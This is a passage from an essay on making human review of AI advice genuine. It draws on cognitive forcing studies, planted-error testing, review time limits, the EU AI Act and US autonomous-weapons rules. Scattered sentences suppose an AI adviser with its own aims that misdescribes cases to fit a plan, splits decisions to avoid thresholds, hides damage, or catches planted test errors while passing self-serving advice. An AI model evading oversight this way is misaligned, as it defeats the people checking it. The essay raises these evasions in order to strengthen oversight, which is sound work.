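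If a team spends 100 hours checking a plan that people use 1,000 times, each decision gets six minutes of checking with no added wait. In the office with ten reviewers and 1,000 recommendations a day, a standing rule that safely settled 760 of them would leave reviewers an hour for each of the other 240. But unusual cases tend to arrive together, because a new illness or a market panic affects many decisions at once. On a day when 500 recommendations fall outside the rule, reviewers have 29 minutes for each and catch 76% of errors instead of 95%.

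A plan fails more seriously when people keep following it after events have departed from it. The target list for Iran was partly such a plan, and people should have stopped relying on it once there were alerts about old records. Patriot also went into Iraq set up for a different kind of war.

A plan needs an expiry date, stated conditions for using it, and a default action for when those conditions no longer hold. The right default depends on which mistake is worse. A commander whose record of a building is out of date can leave it off the target list, while a crew defending a city against missiles may do better to fire. If nobody has chosen a default, a hurried person will probably treat the new case as if the plan covered it.

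An inspector can check past decisions against a plan to see which fell outside it, and compare the date of the plan's last review with the date someone used it. She can't tell from the signatures whether the people who approved the plan had read it, but she can test it on old cases. An AI adviser with aims of its own could still do as much harm as the plan's limits allow, or describe an unusual case so that it seems to fit. For that reason, something other than the adviser should decide whether the plan applies.

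### Acting first and keeping a way back

When the outage cost $500 a minute, installing the repair unchecked meant an average loss of $20,000, and the best short check cut the total only to about $17,000. Suppose the engineer can copy the records in five minutes and, if the repair is bad, restore them in half an hour. The copy costs $2,500 of outage, and a 2% chance of a $15,000 restoration adds an average of $300. For an average total of $2,800, she can install the repair as soon as the copy is made and read the code afterwards.

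Doctors do the same when they start antibiotics within the hour and stop them if the laboratory results point to something else. The bomber crews of June 1980 started their engines while officers checked the warning. These examples show that the method can work, though nobody seems to have measured how often the later check happens.

Checks left until after an action may be put off, because the next decision is more urgent than reviewing the last one. The overdue review after the school strike is one example. Cigna left it to patients to start the check by appealing.

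On Juniper routers, an engineer can apply a change in a mode that restores the old settings after ten minutes unless she confirms the new ones. If she forgets, or the change cuts off her connection, the router returns to settings that worked. Few actions outside computing can undo themselves, but an organisation can apply the same principle by letting an emergency approval lapse unless somebody renews it.

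Actions also become harder to reverse with time, as other programmers build on a code change or a bank customer spends the money. Even a reversible step may provoke an opponent, since bombers with their engines running look much like bombers about to attack. Being able to undo actions protects people from an adviser with its own aims, whatever they are, as long as the adviser can't hide the damage until it is too late.

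An inspector can see how long each action was in effect before someone reviewed it. If reviewers have reversed nothing for a year, either the advice was excellent or the reviews were careless. She would have to recheck a sample herself to find out which.

### Full checks for the gravest decisions

Reviewers who can't check everything can focus on the decisions that would do most harm if wrong. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a US military instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-written code as unverified. All of it must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write, and a person must approve changes to functions that affect security or safety. If one change in 20 affects those functions, a person must approve 50 of every 1,000 changes. Flaws in the other 950 could also help attackers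 or cause accidents, so limiting approval to those 50 depends on people sorting the changes correctly.

Reviewers don't naturally prioritize cases by their stakes. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades, but also about picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The workshops recorded how people worked and felt, but don't show which approach caught the most errors.

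People who want speed can also redefine what counts as high stakes. The US Department of Homeland Security used to require human oversight of AI that affected safety or rights, and of AI used for significant or final decisions. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department now requires it for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. An official could argue that oversight isn't required because the output was only one of several considerations. The revised policy also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, if the waiver is lawful and the reasons are recorded.

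An adviser could stay under a threshold by splitting one large decision into many small ones. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and criminals try to avoid this by making several smaller deposits. Banks respond by adding up related deposits, and a reviewer could add up related recommendations in the same way.

An inspector can test whether the sorting was honest by reclassifying a sample of the cases that received no full check. But for the cases that supposedly received one, she needs some evidence of the reviewer's own work.

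### An answer before the advice

One way to get such a trace is to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from safety-critical work in medicine and aviation, where checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" serve the same purpose.

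*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, brought this approach to AI advice. The experiment, with 199 participants, compared three designs with two that simply explained the AI's advice. One design had people decide before seeing the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance significantly more than the explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a practical problem for any company that sells software to the people who will use it. The benefit went mainly to participants who enjoy effortful thinking.

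Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes longer, which matters most when people are hurried. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles about treating sick aliens, people under time pressure who answered first copied less of the flawed advice. But at their pace they would treat about 22 patients in 20 minutes, compared with 29 for people who saw the advice at once, and their average score was only two points higher. On a ward with a queue, deciding first could easily do more harm than good. The delay makes sense where one copied mistake is far worse than seven people waiting longer.

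Deciding before seeing an AI's advice may have a different drawback for professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step didn't make the task take longer. Deciding first seems to make people trust themselves more, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them miss out on good advice.

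Under enough pressure, a reviewer who must enter an answer before seeing the AI's advice will enter anything. An inspector can catch this fairly easily, because a real first answer is sometimes wrong and sometimes differs from the AI's. If a reviewer enters the same value in every case, or switches to the AI's answer whenever the two differ, the first answers are a formality. A reviewer who has the AI open in another window would be harder to catch.

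### Minimum times and daily limits

A simpler design keeps the approval button locked until a set time has passed. A two-minute lock on each of the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied would have taken 10,000 hours of their time. At $150 an hour, that is $1.5 million, or $5 per claim. Two minutes may not be enough for an adequate check, but the lock would have stopped doctors from signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

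US law limits how fast laboratory staff can screen for cervical cancer. In 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported on laboratories whose staff rushed through smear tests and missed cancers. Congress passed a law the next year, and under its rules a technologist may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no fewer than eight hours. That allows just under five minutes per slide. The laboratory must also have a second qualified person rescreen at least 10% of the slides that looked normal. The effect of the limit is hard to isolate because the law also introduced inspections and skill tests.

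A limit on how many cases a person may check suits work that arrives steadily and can wait until the next day. If a Patriot crew had to spend a minimum time on each decision, the incoming missile could hit before that time was up. Emergencies therefore need an override, but people in a hurry will come to see many things as emergencies. Limits also tend to loosen when machines do part of the checking. For example, if a technologist looks only at the parts of a slide that an imaging system has picked out, the slide counts as half, so she may screen twice as many.

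Locking the approval button for a minimum time exposes a shortage of reviewers, although it can't make them read, and they can answer e-mails until it unlocks. If each approval needs ten minutes, a reviewer can sign at most 48 in an eight-hour shift. Any excess becomes a backlog that managers can see, whereas without the minimum, the checks would get shorter without anyone noticing. An inspector can also tell that 500 approvals by one person in one day can't all be genuine.

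### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. If the screener flags the picture, the machine reveals that it was a test. It also records any fake threats she misses.

Real bombs are so rare that a screener could otherwise go a whole career without seeing one, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for tools among cluttered objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers face the same problem when AI advice is nearly always right. Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors as a way to pay reviewers for effort, but planted errors also help an employer who pays nothing extra.

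Suppose the office adds 50 planted errors a day to its 1,000 recommendations. Each item then gets 13.7 minutes instead of 14.4, and reviewers miss about one more real error every three days. In return, the manager can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch. When the office's load doubled, reviewers caught only 12 errors and the system seemed to be improving. If they had also caught only 30% of the planted errors, the manager could have divided 12 by 0.3 and estimated that there were about 40 real errors.

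The estimate is right only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. An adviser that chooses its errors may choose a kind that nobody thought to plant. A test can also miss the weak part of the process. For example, pictures on an X-ray screen can't test whether airport officers search passengers properly. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

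Someone has to remove each planted error before anybody acts on it. Otherwise it could be mistaken for real data, as stray test data was in the missile warning of November 1979 and at Knight Capital in 2011. Planting a false entry in a list of bombing targets would be reckless, so the military would have to run such tests only in rehearsals, where officers are calmer and may behave better than in real operations.

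Planting errors in the AI's advice is the best way for an inspector to find out whether reviewers check it, because a reviewer who only signs will let the errors through. The inspector could supply the errors herself, so that the organisation doesn't design its own test.

### Software as the checker

Software can check advice within almost any decision window, but the user then has to trust the checker. The amount of trust needed depends on the kind of check. A program that blocks orders above a limit, or compares an address with a public map, follows a rule that people can examine in advance. A second AI that judges whether the first one's advice is wise follows no such rule, and it may share the first one's mistakes. People can measure its detection rate with planted errors, as they would for human reviewers. That works for honest mistakes, but a checker with aims of its own could catch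 every planted error and still let through advice that served those aims.

### Liability and compulsory records

A company that adopts any of these designs alone must pay for the time they take, and rivals that don't adopt them can charge less. The slide limit avoids this problem because it applies to every laboratory in the country. Liability also applies to everyone, and it lets each company choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. It doesn't delay decisions, because companies pay only after harm occurs.

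Liability is a weak check when damages come late, victims can't prove their case, or companies can't pay. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, partly addresses the problem of proof. It covers software, and it lets a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But the directive deals with defective products, so it does little about a bank or hospital that bought sound software and stopped checking its advice.

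Fear of liability may also lead people to approve AI advice. A doctor who overruled correct advice and harmed a patient would probably be harder to defend in court than one who followed wrong advice.

A court can order a company to hand over its logs, and a record of 1.2 seconds per denial would be damaging. So courts can tell whether someone checked the advice or just signed off on it, but only in the few cases that reach them, and only if the logs exist. A rule could require every organisation to record when advice appeared, what the person opened before deciding, how long the decision took and whether it differed from the advice. Software can collect this without slowing anyone down. But the log can't show whether the person paid attention, and people who know that an inspector will read it can leave documents open on the screen, so it would mainly catch those who don't try to fake a check.

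### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. The developer must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

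None of these duties applies yet, so there is no evidence from enforcement. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act exempts military systems.

The Act doesn't set a minimum time, a maximum workload or a detection rate. Faas and colleagues cite an analysis by Sterz and others, who argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the system, self-control and the motivation to do the job. An inspector can confirm the power to intervene by pressing the stop button, and can ask about training, but she can't see motivation. An overseer who meets all four conditions could still have only 15 seconds per exam answer. Whether a university that allowed only 15 seconds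 would be breaking the law depends on how courts interpret "effectively".

The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that this is disproportionate. Requiring two people doubles the work, and under pressure each may assume that the other has looked carefully. The system must also log who confirmed the match, but an inspector couldn't tell from the log whether both people had actually checked it.

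### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on this subject is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so it slows combat only slightly. Its main check is a review by senior officials before the military develops a weapon and again before the weapon enters service.

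On paper, this review is demanding. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, counts 11 requirements beyond the usual legal and safety rules, each needing considerable evidence. It argues that perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigour is that no part of the department had tried to pass it. But that would also be true if people had found ways to avoid the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the updated directive still allows waivers in some cases and leaves key terms ambiguous. When DefenseScoop asked over several months how the reviews were going, the department stayed quiet, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a review had taken place or, if so, whether it was genuine.

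The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* would also have done little to protect the school in Minab. Under the directive, everyone who authorises or operates autonomous weapons should take appropriate care, and trained operators should be able to understand the controls readily. But the senior review covers weapons that choose targets themselves. Maven suggests targets to officers who formally decide, so the hurried approval of a list falls outside that review.

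The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No update has been published, so it is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. Meanwhile, its doctrine has moved towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the military revised in April without announcing it. The principles envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and give the speed of future warfare as a reason. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

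Congress may write some of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require ways for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to pick nuclear targets. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes, doesn't describe what such judgment would look like.

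The records would be more useful to an inspector than a definition. If they covered advisory systems like Maven, she could see what information commanders had in front of them, including any alert that it was outdated, and when they approved the target. She would still need staff to read the records. Liang reports that the administration proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to verify that the systems work in realistic conditions.

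The bill may not become law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its own version by four votes in July. Liang describes the House text as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. The Senate had not taken up its version by 17 November. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, and if Congress doesn't pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the next Congress has to start again.
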